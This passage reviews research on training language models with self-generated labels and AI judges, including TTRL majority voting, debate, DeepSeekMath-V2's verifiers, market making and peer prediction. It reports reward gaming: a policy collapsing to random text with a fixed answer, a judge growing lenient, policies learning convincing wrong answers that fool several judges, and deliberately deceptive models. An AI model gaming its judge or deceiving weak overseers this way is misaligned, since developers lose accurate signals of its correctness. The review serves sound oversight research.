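After the initial examples, nothing trains the model to judge. Its judging changes only because both roles share the same parameters.

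Most of the evidence of improvement comes from GPT-4, which compared the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts. The model's win rate rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over two rounds. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later versions. But the average answer more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced the verdicts. On tests with known answers, the model got slightly worse. Its accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of difficult science questions.

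The judge agreed with people about which of two answers was better in 65.1% of cases before it saw any judging examples, 78.7% after it trained on them, and 81.7% after two rounds of self-training. The human rankings therefore account for 13.6 points of the gain and self-training for 3.0. Another outside model, Claude 2, also had some influence, since the researchers used its comparisons to decide when to stop each round.

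### A model that ranks its own judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trains the model directly to judge. The model takes a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two judgements of one answer and picks the more accurate. The judge first scores each answer 11 times. For each prompt, the meta-judge then compares judgements of the answer whose scores varied most, two at a time and in both orders. A chess-style rating system ranks these judgements, and DPO trains the model to prefer the best to the worst.

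The researchers ran four rounds with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and trained the judge in the first two. The model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, again with GPT-4 as the evaluator. The same procedure without the meta-judge reached 35.5%, so training the judge added about 4 points.

The evidence that the judge itself improved is weaker. On 170 pairs of answers, the final model agreed with GPT-4's preference 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original model and 53.0% for the model trained without a meta-judge. With so few pairs, differences of this size could be due to chance. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement did not last.

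The meta-judge also developed strong biases. Given two judgements with different scores, it preferred the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. When the scores were equal, its preference for the first judgement rose from 48% to 88%. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The researchers measured this on answers from the original model, so better answers can't explain the rise. Scores so close to the maximum also leave little room to reward a better answer.

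### The most common answer as the label

In mathematics, a model can label its own answers by majority vote, without writing any judgements. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common final answer as correct. They then trained the model on 32 of those attempts, with a reward of 1 for matching the majority and 0 otherwise. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, so called because the model trains on the test questions without their answers. There is no separate judge to update, since the labels come from the model's votes and change as the model changes.

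The gains hold up when the tests are scored against known answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 31.1% to 54.9% on average over four tests. On one of the four, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

The method worked on AIME even though the majority answer was right on only 37% of the questions at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain that a wrong label can still produce correct rewards, because if the model's wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from the wrong label and correctly earn a reward of 0. They found that 92% of the rewards were correct.

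That figure makes the rewards look better than they are, because it counts every reward equally. Suppose 5 of 32 attempts share a wrong majority answer, 2 are right, and the other 25 are wrong in different ways. The rewards are correct for those 25 attempts, or 78%. But under GRPO's formula, each of the 5 wrong attempts in the majority gets an advantage of about +2.3, and each of the 2 right ones gets −0.4, so the policy learns the wrong answer on that question. The overall gain must come from questions on which the majority was right or became right as the model improved.

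The model also needs to know enough before training starts. Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on five difficulty levels of another mathematics test. Its accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. Before training, it had scored about the same on both (26% and 22%), which suggests something other than mathematical skill was limiting it. On the easiest level, its answers shrank from about 2,300 tokens to about 620, so some of the gain may come from finishing more answers before reaching the 3,072-token limit.

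### What happens when voting continues

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of reward for longer runs on larger question sets. On two of their three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new questions matched that of a model trained on true answers.

The third set had 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy on new questions again rose about as fast as with true answers, peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, just as the reward for agreement jumped. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This maximizes the reward because a model that always gives one answer always agrees with itself.

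Three changes helped. One was to stop training at the peak, which a labelled sample of 1% of the problems was enough to find. Another was to train only on the third of the problems with the largest majorities, which delayed the collapse. Choosing those problems required no true answers. The last was to take all the labels from the original model and keep them fixed. This made training much more stable and gave similar accuracy, so updating the labels had brought little benefit. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports that separating the reward from the current policy reduces collapse.

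Later work tries to identify which votes to trust. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that on complex problems the majority may reflect a systematic error, and that keeping only the winning answer discards the information in the other votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions and also uses the votes to mark some answers as wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer can gain votes from round to round, and how checks with a tool can correct it using evidence from outside the model. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), there is still no formal account of when a model's self-generated labels are reliable.

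### Debate wins

A developer who trains debaters already has a record of who won each debate and could use it to train the judge in three steps.

1. Two debaters argue, and the judge picks a winner.
2. The developer stores the transcript with the winner as its label.
3. The debaters train on their wins and losses, and the judge trains to predict the stored winner from the transcript.

The judge appears almost perfect before the first update because the labels are its own verdicts. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, the judge was frozen and its verdicts were right in 77% of debates. Training it on wins would have given it wrong labels for the other 23%, the debates on which it needed correction.

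Debaters' arguments can contain information that is new to the judge, but a win shows only that the judge was persuaded. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* assigned each debater a statement, forbade it to concede and called winning "the primary objective". Weaker AI models did not correct their judgements through these debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate improved verdicts only when the critic was better at recognising correct answers than the judge was on its own.

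Wins also become less reliable as the debaters train, so a late win is a poorer label than an early one. When Kenton and colleagues repeated their experiment with a deliberately weakened judge, a rebuttal from the generator raised the generator's accuracy almost to the level reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The judge's verdicts still got worse at about the same rate, from a lower starting point. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the signal can even reverse once the debaters are more capable than the judge, because training then reinforces sophisticated errors. It adds that developers mainly use this kind of self-play to produce training data for weaker models.

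These studies kept the judge fixed or did not train it on wins, so they are only indirect evidence about a judge trained on wins. To see the danger, suppose the judge can't follow a certain kind of argument and gives the critic a 55% chance of being right whenever the critic uses one. The critic wins all these debates, and training on the wins moves the judge's estimate from 55% towards 100%. The generator then gets almost no reward whether its answer is right or wrong. With scores this close together, GRPO's comparison mostly reflects noise.

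*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes a debate in which the proposer's best strategy is always to propose the true label. But the result assumes a fixed verifier that both debaters know, so it does not cover a judge that learns from debate wins, because that judge changes during training and depends on the debaters.

A method's name may not show where its labels come from. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), a model practises by comparing conflicting answers to the same question, but it is trained on ground truth, with a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one.

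### Convincing errors on GSM8K

Zhou tested whether a model's approval of its own answers still predicts correctness once the model trains on that approval. In each round, a Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and judged them without seeing the true answers. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. A separate program compared the final answers with the true ones, but only to audit the run.

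The model had to answer in a short, fixed format with its usual reasoning switched off. This kept its accuracy low on questions it could otherwise solve, so it had many mistakes to disguise.

On the full test of 1,319 questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 over two rounds, averaged over three runs, while its true accuracy stayed near 0.20. The pattern was the same over five rounds.

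Either a more lenient judge or more convincing answers could have caused the rise. To separate the two, Zhou had the original, frozen judge grade the wrong answers from before and after training. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the answers had become more convincing. The false positives after training were shorter on average and no more elaborate, with clean structure but wrong arithmetic.

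A control run shows that the reward was responsible. When Zhou used the same questions and algorithm but rewarded the model for matching the true answer, the judge's pass rate tracked accuracy, which rose by 0.03.

Judges that took no part in the training were also fooled. The table gives results from one run, with Youden's index measuring how well each judge separates correct answers from wrong ones.

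| Judge | False-positive rate before | After | Youden's index before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Requiring three model families to agree therefore offered little protection. Using their unanimous approval as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers the three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. A larger judge that had no part in the reward accepted 85%, up from 56%.

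The effect does not appear in every run. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. The effect was weaker with Llama, whose judge was stricter at the start. It can also occur without training. When a judge picked its favourite of 16 attempts at a programming problem, the gap between its approval rate and the true pass rate on hidden tests grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the quality of the chosen programs barely changed.

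### How large the gap can get

Let a be the policy's accuracy. A judge that accepts wrong answers at the rate FPR and rejects correct ones at the rate FNR has a pass rate of a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)FPR. Subtracting a gives the gap between the pass rate and accuracy:

gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR ≤ 1 − a.

By definition, the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, because a judge can overrate only wrong answers. Training brought the gap close to this limit for the 4-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy was 0.21 before training, so the limit was 0.79, and the gap reached 0.74.

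When the same model could reason before answering, its initial accuracy was 0.84 on a related set of questions. The limit fell to 0.16, and the gap after training was 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy was 0.89 and the judge slightly underrated the answers.

A judge can have a small gap and still miss many errors. In the run with an accuracy of 0.84, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. It saw few wrong answers, but would see many more if the policy moved on to harder questions.

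Zhou suggests estimating the risk before training by multiplying the share of wrong answers by the judge's initial false-positive rate. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this gives 0.79 × 0.65 = 0.51. The product can rank settings by risk but does not predict the size of the gap.

### Commit-first judging

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge answer the question itself before it assesses the candidate answer. The paper calls the candidate's influence on the judge "anchoring", which has nothing to do with a truth anchor. In commit-first judging,

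1. the judge reads the question and the candidate answer,
2. it writes down its own final answer before making any comparison,
3. and it accepts the candidate only if the two final answers match.

On a sample of 128 questions, a judge told to recompute the answer and to reject the candidate when uncertain still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers, compared with 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first. On the full test, when the candidate was hidden until the judge had solved the problem, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

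The method also worked as a training reward. Over three runs of self-training, the version that hides the candidate accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the policy was not rewarded for convincing errors. But the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

A commit-first judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. If the candidate hasn't influenced the judge's answer, the false-positive rate can't exceed the share of wrongly answered questions that the judge also gets wrong. In this experiment the judge solved 93% of the problems, so the limit was about 7%. This case was unusually favourable, because the format weakened the policy by stopping it from reasoning, while the judge could work the problems out. At the edge of a model's ability, the judge may fail on the same questions as the policy.

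A judge that solves only 30% of the questions accepts about 30% of the correct answers, so most correct answers get no reward. If it repeats the policy's mistake on 10% of the wrong answers, its Youden's index is 0.2. If the judge and policy are similar models and the judge repeats the mistake on half of the wrong answers, the index is −0.2, and the judge is more likely to reward a wrong answer than a correct one.

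Zhou found such a threshold on the programming problems, where the judge again chose from 16 attempts. Committing first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own programs were mostly wrong. The method also requires final answers that a program can compare, so it does not apply directly to essays or research plans.

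Commit-first judging resembles majority voting because both reward an answer for agreeing with another attempt. It is more reliable when the judge has more time, better tools or greater skill than the policy, and when the two make different mistakes.

### When self-generated labels are defensible

Self-generated labels are easiest to defend when the model is usually able to produce the correct answer but does not do so consistently. Voting can then make its best answer more frequent, as it did early in the mathematics experiments.

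The risk is also smaller when the reward still depends partly on true answers. In *AudioRSI*, Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. An attempt earned 1 point for the right answer, a bonus for the correct format, and up to 1 more point depending on how often a critic preferred its reasoning to that of seven other attempts. The critic was a copy of the model. Every 200 updates, a copy of the current model replaced it, unless the current model had become less accurate than the critic on a batch of training questions.

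With these weights, a wrong answer can never get more reward than a right one, and it gets the same reward only if it wins all of the critic's comparisons and the right answer loses all of them. The trained model scored 76.1% on one audio test, compared with 74.6% for a similar system trained without the critic.

In another run, which used a frozen external judge, accuracy on unfamiliar tests was lower at every checkpoint in the second half of training than in the run with the updated critic. The two runs also used different judges, but Fan and colleagues found that replacing the critic too rarely lost most of the gain, which suggests that the updates themselves helped. Every update had to pass a check against true answers, so the result does not support a judge that learns from its own verdicts alone.

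A developer who uses self-generated labels needs audit labels to detect failure, because rising confidence, agreement and pass rates are not signs of progress. In Zhou's main experiment, the pass rate rose by 22 points while accuracy changed by less than 1 point. An audit of 200 answers would reveal a gap that large, since an accuracy of 20% measured on 200 answers is typically off by about 3 points.

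The audit should also report the false-positive rate on wrong answers separately. If the policy is 84% accurate, 200 answers will include only about 32 wrong ones, so the developer may need to collect more.

The developer can look for some warning signs without knowing the true answers. They can count how often the policy gives the same final answer to unrelated questions, swap the order of two judgements to see whether the verdict changes, and have each new judge rescore a fixed set of old answers. If the average score on that set rises, the judge has become more lenient. None of these checks would have caught the convincing errors on GSM8K, where the answers looked normal and judges from other families also accepted them. If the pass rate rises but accuracy on the audit labels does not, the developer should stop the run and return to the last version in which both were improving.

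## Using a later, better-informed verdict as the label

A judge learns nothing about correctness by repeating its own quick verdicts, but it may learn from a slower verdict on the same answer. The slower verdict might come from the judge itself after a debate, from several judges working separately, or from a person with more time. Training the judge on the slower verdict has four steps.

1. The judge reads a transcript and gives it a quick score.
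2. A longer examination of the same answer produces a later verdict. It may add critiques, repeated checks, tools or hours of human work.
3. The judge trains to predict the later verdict from the original transcript alone.
4. In the next round, the longer examination uses the improved judge, so the later verdicts may improve too.

As with any label, the judge's score converges to the average later verdict for each kind of transcript. Suppose it first scores a certain kind of proof 0.8, then lowers the score to 0.55 on average after reading critiques. Training teaches it to give 0.55 from the start. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* explains that an ideal reasoner would have no such shift to learn, because the belief it expects to hold later equals the belief it holds now. Real judges often shift in predictable ways, and a judge that has learned the shift can skip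 the longer examination next time.

### When a second look helps

The later verdict has to be more accurate than the quick one. Suppose a judge's quick verdicts are right on 700 of 1,000 answers, and a longer examination overturns 150 of them, 120 rightly and 30 wrongly. The later verdicts are right on 700 + 120 − 30 = 790 answers. Accuracy rises exactly when the longer examination corrects more errors than it introduces, so a developer can test for an improvement by getting true labels for a sample of the disagreements.

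That sample includes none of the 180 wrong verdicts that the longer examination did not change. Training on the later verdicts reinforces those mistakes, so an audit also needs some answers on which the two verdicts agree.

As with human labellers, a majority vote among verifiers reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If nine verifiers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

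Most groups of verifiers make both independent and shared errors. Suppose each verifier is right 80% of the time on five-sixths of the answers and 20% of the time on the rest, where they share a weakness. Taking the majority verdict raises overall accuracy from 70% to 82%. The majority is right on 98% of the ordinary answers but only 2% of the others, so about nine in ten of its remaining mistakes come from the shared weakness. Training the judge on the majority's verdicts would raise its average accuracy but make it less accurate where it was already weak.

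### How DeepSeekMath-V2 labels its own proofs

The most developed example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge of mathematical proofs that eventually needed no new human labels. Competition proofs suit the method because they have no short final answer for a program to compare, but an expert can check them without a reference solution.

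They collected 17,503 proof problems from contests and had a language model write and refine solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The judge, which they call the verifier, learned to write a list of flaws followed by a score. If its output followed the required format, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the mathematician's.

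A verifier can earn this reward by scoring a bad proof correctly while inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore asked experts to grade the verifier's analyses, and trained a meta-verifier on those grades to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average quality of the analyses on held-out proofs from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier, without changing the accuracy of the scores. Because the same meta-verifier was used for training and measurement, the gain may partly reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly, even if they are no better.

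The policy then trained on the verifier's scores. It wrote a proof and an assessment of that proof, and its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the assessment's score. A proof that scored zero could still earn 0.24 if the assessment was honest and well argued, but it earned nothing if the assessment claimed the proof was perfect.

As the policy improved, its errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues first ran the verifier several times on each proof to point annotators to possible flaws, and then automated the labelling.

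1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes m assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

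This rule, unlike a majority vote, lets a few analyses that find a real flaw outweigh many that miss it. Suppose each analysis has a 30% chance of finding the flaw in a certain proof, and the meta-verifier always confirms real flaws. Out of nine analyses, a majority would find the flaw 10% of the time, at least two would find it 80% of the time, and at least one would find it 96% of the time.

The meta-verifier is essential to the rule. Suppose each analysis has a 10% chance of reporting a flaw in a correct proof. With nine analyses, 61% of correct proofs would get at least one false alarm. If the meta-verifier wrongly confirms one false alarm in 20, and a single confirmed flaw is enough to lower the label, only about 4% of correct proofs get a wrong label. The design relies on a stated flaw being easier to check than to find, which is also the hope behind debate. The meta-verifier can't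 help if the verifier never finds the flaw. The flawed proof then gets a label of 1 however many analyses are run, and the verifier is trained to accept it.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no agreement rate. Their other evidence is the finished system's performance. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. The system started with 64 candidate proofs per problem and revised them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64, and on the others it usually identified the real gaps in its proofs.

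These results make it unlikely that the verifier had drifted far from the truth in competition mathematics. They don't show how much the automatic labels contributed, because Shao and colleagues did not compare the system with one trained only on expert labels. The verifier also started from expert scores, so the experiment shows that later verdicts can extend human labels but doesn't show whether they could replace human labels from the start.

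### Verdicts reached after a critique

A developer could also have the judge give one verdict without a critique and a second after reading one, then use the second as the label for the first. The experiments behind *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* show when the second verdict is likely to be better. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe them in *When does debate help a weak judge?* The experiments used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, so that a program could check every verdict. In the baseline, a form of consultancy, a strong model defended its own answer to a weaker judge. In the debate, another copy of the strong model also said whether it agreed with the answer and argued for its view.

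They measured the judge with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives acceptances and rejections equal weight.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
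| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The checking rates cover only verdicts that turned out to be correct. In all five pairings, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone does not predict whether debate will help. The benefit of debate depended on whether the critic classified answers better than the judge did alone. In the last two pairings, the critic had little or no advantage over the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's claims without testing them.

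One programming problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the program ruled out only sums below n. The judge, working alone, tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic then pointed out the correct minimum and gave a failing case. The judge derived the minimum itself, worked through n = 3 and s = 3, where the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

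In a case from the gpt-oss pairing, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0. The judge drew up a table of checks that listed a special case for n = 0 that wasn't in the program, and confidently dismissed the objection. The longer examination produced a wrong label even though it contained the right information.

In the three successful pairings, the critic mostly helped the judge reject wrong answers, except with Opus, where the largest change was in accepting more correct ones. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, and the judge reached the same verdict from the critic's first message alone as after a full debate in 94 to 99% of cases. Rebuttals may still help during training, since Kenton and colleagues found that one helped when they trained a policy against a weakened judge.

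Elasky and colleagues recommend two checks before using debate to label a new kind of answer. The developer should first measure, on a small labelled sample, whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone, and then read some short debates to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims. If either check fails, more rounds of debate are unlikely to help.

The pattern comes from only five pairings, and the gain for Qwen3.5-122B shrank when the researchers used a simpler prompt for the judge. They also did not train any model on the improved verdicts. The method may not suit olympiad problems. In pilot debates on recent ones, models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps, so a critic can correctly refute a step and lead the judge to reject a correct answer.

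### Rewarding critics for what their critiques achieve

For critiques to improve later verdicts, the critic needs its own training signal. In the earlier debate experiments, critics rewarded for persuading the judge learned to condemn everything. Another option is to reward the critic if the policy's revised answer is better than the original.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) tests this on creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. Kim and colleagues argue that improvement alone is a poor guide because a capable policy may improve its answer while ignoring the critique. In a control experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model revised its answers to a writing test under different conditions.

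| Critique supplied | Gain on a 100-point writing test |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Generic advice | 1.01 |
| A trained critic's comments on a different answer | 0.55 |
| The same critic's comments on this answer | 2.78 |

About a third of the gain would therefore have happened anyway. To give the critic credit only for the rest, Kim and colleagues use a score called TAISCORE. The critic writes four critiques of one answer, and the policy revises the answer once for each critique. A fixed judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads the task, answer, critique and revision. It gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the policy followed it and whether that aspect of the answer improved. The critic trains on these scores with GRPO, while the policy trains to prefer revisions that a separate comparison rated above the originals.

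The policy's score on the writing test rose from 72.3 to 76.0. It reached 75.6 when the critic's reward was based only on whether the revision was better, and 75.2 when it was based on how good the critique looked by itself. Alternating between updates to the critic and the policy raised the score to 76.7. People who compared answers to 49 prompts preferred the alternating version on 36 and the single-stage version on 5, with 8 ties. Kim and colleagues also found that the policy improved more with a critic trained for it than with critics trained for smaller models.

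The later verdict is better informed because the judge can see the revision that the critique led to, but it is still a model's opinion of quality. When Claude Opus 4.8 scored a sample of the same revisions, it agreed with the judge on the best critique for 89.5% of prompts. This rules out a preference peculiar to one judge, but not one that both models share. On this evidence, the method suits tasks where the aim is better writing. For factual claims, the verdict used as the reward would need to depend on whether the revision is correct.

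### Predicting what a person will end up believing

The later verdict can also come from a person. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposes training a model to predict what someone will believe after hearing all the relevant arguments. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure uses a predictor, an adversary and a person.

1. The predictor estimates the probability that the person will finally answer "yes".
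2. The adversary writes an argument intended to move that estimate as far as possible.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new estimate. The two models repeat these steps until the estimate stops changing.
4. The person reads all the arguments and states a final probability.
5. The predictor trains to bring each of its estimates closer to the person's final probability. The adversary's reward is the size of the change that each argument caused.

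The developer then discards the adversary and uses the predictor. The name comes from an analogy with a market in which the predictor sets the price and the adversary profits by moving it. A stable price suggests that no remaining argument would change the person's mind. A judge trained this way could learn to give the verdict a person would reach after a long debate, without holding the debate each time.

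The adversary must care only about its current argument, a property called myopia. Suppose the evidence as a whole would move the estimate from 0.5 to 0.9. An adversary that presents it all at once earns 0.4. An adversary that wants the highest total could first present a misleading part that lowers the estimate to 0.2, and then present the rest, for a total of 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0. The predictor needs a similar restriction, because otherwise it could make predictions that come true because they influence the person.

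Even if both models behave as intended, the predictor learns what convinces the person. Hubinger acknowledges that the process could settle on a false belief if false arguments are more convincing than true ones. He hopes letting the adversary question earlier versions of itself and inspect their internal workings would expose lies. The process may also never settle, since every answer may have a counterargument that would sway the person at least briefly.

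A comment on the post raises another limitation, which is that the person has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments, whereas a debate judge only has to decide which side is right about one disputed point. For example, someone who can add only two numbers at a time needs 1,023 additions to check the sum of 1,024 numbers. In a debate, the two sides can narrow their disagreement to half of the list, then a quarter, and reach a single number after ten steps.

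We lack evidence that the proposal works. Holmes (2024) showed in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* that openly available language models can play the roles, but had not yet implemented the training steps.

### Scoring reports against other reports

Peer prediction is a set of methods for paying people to report honestly when nobody can check the answers. It pays for a report that helps predict someone else's, on the assumption that two people who both look at the truth will give related answers. Paying people simply to agree does not work, because they can all say "yes" every time.

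Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. Several models, the participants, answer a question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely participant t was to give answer A_t, first without any help and then after reading participant s's answer A_s. Participant s earns

log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t).

If A_s raises the expert's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, s earns log(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47. An answer that doesn't change the probability earns 0. The expert is scored on how well it forecasts the participants' answers, so a judge trained in this role would learn to predict what the participants say, whether or not it is true.

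Suppose two participants each judge statements correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, and half the statements are true. They agree on 68% of statements, and an honest report earns 0.07 on average. If both always say "yes", the expert can already predict every report, so both earn 0. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is still an equilibrium, which economists call uninformative. Both could also swap "yes" and "no", as described earlier, and still earn 0.07.

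A different strategy is more dangerous for AI judges. Suppose half the statements are long, and both participants report whether a statement is long instead of whether it is true. Their reports always match, and once the expert has learned this pattern, each report scores log 2 = 0.69, ten times the score for honesty. Qiu, Carroll and Allen prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium has a higher score. But in their model, participants can only report their private answers or some transformation of them, so the result does not cover reporting a feature that everyone can see.

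The theorem also assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another. A second theorem relaxes this assumption when there are many participants and experts drawn from the same population, and lying can then bring only a small gain. Both results concern one participant acting alone to deceive the others, and the researchers largely leave coordinated groups to future work.

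In the main experiment, the researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used peer prediction scores from a 135-million-parameter expert to choose good and bad answers for further training. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge. In separate tests, ordinary judges did worse than chance at recognising deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold.

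The result is encouraging for weak judges, but the conditions were favourable. The participants were four copies of one model, and only one had instructions to deceive, so an honest answer usually helped predict other honest answers. The method does not protect against a misconception that all the participants share, because repeating the misconception helps predict what the others will say.

### Markets that settle themselves

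A prediction market normally pays forecasters once an event settles the question. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, who wrote *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the event with a later forecast. Forecasters give their probabilities one after another, and each sees the earlier ones. After every forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast r then stands in for the truth. A forecaster who changed the probability from q₀ to q₁ earns

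r log(q₁ / q₀) + (1 − r) log[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)].

Raising the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 scores 0.25 if the last forecast is 0.9, and -0.17 if it is 0.4. Repeating the previous forecast scores 0, so everyone scores 0 in the uninformative equilibrium where they all do this.

Because later forecasters read the earlier forecasts, someone could exaggerate to push the final forecast towards certainty, which pays more. To prevent this, the last k forecasters receive a flat fee, so everyone else's forecast is at least k steps from the end. Enough new evidence arrives over those steps to make any one person's influence small. The proof gives a formula for k. If each forecaster has a private clue that is right 80% of the time, 21 later forecasters are enough to keep anyone's influence on the expected final forecast below one percentage point. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the formula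 requires 149.

This is the closest theoretical model of a judge that trains on its own later verdicts. The proof depends on conditions that such a judge only partly meets.

| Assumption | A judge and later copies of itself |
|---|---|
| Everyone starts from the same beliefs and knows it | Roughly true of identical copies, less so once training changes the judge |
| Everyone updates correctly on what they read | Often false, as when gpt-oss-20B dismissed a correct objection |
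| Each forecaster has new evidence, independent of the others' once the truth is known | False if every copy reads the same transcript and has the same weaknesses; more plausible if tools, searches or different models supply the evidence |
| Every clue is at least slightly informative | False for a flaw that no copy can detect |
| Each forecaster chooses a strategy separately | False if one set of parameters produces both the early and the final verdicts |

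The last condition matters most for co-training. An equilibrium only guarantees that no player gains by changing strategy alone. When the training algorithm updates a judge that also supplies the later verdict, its earlier and later verdicts change together. The judge can then reduce its loss by making its later verdicts easier to predict, for instance by ignoring the debate. Holding the later verdicts fixed during each update removes the direct incentive to do this, but the judge can still drift that way over several rounds if the updated judge produces the next set of labels.

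The market's designers suggest a stronger safeguard, which is to put k trusted forecasters last if they are available. Honest reporting is then the best strategy for the forecaster just before them, and in turn for each earlier forecaster. For a judge, the trusted forecasters could be experts who examine a random sample of the debates after the models have finished. The judge would not know which debates the experts will examine, so it would have to predict their verdict on every debate.

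## Testing whether judging skill carries over to questions without checkable answers

Asking experts to examine a sample of debates works only if the experts can settle the questions. They may never agree on whether a research plan is sound or a short story is good. But labels for mathematics and code are plentiful, so a developer could train the judge on questions with known answers, use it on all the others, and hope that its skill carries over.

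The theory of scoring rules does not guarantee that judging skill will carry over, because it covers only the kinds of transcripts that receive labels. Only an experiment can show how well the judge does on other kinds.

### What would have to carry over

To measure how much skill carries over, a developer can pick a field and test three judges on the same answers from it, half of them right and half wrong. Let A₀ be the accuracy of the judge before training, A₁ its accuracy after training only on labels from other fields, and A₂ its accuracy after training on this field's own labels. The share of the possible gain that carries over is

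(A₁ − A₀) / (A₂ − A₀).

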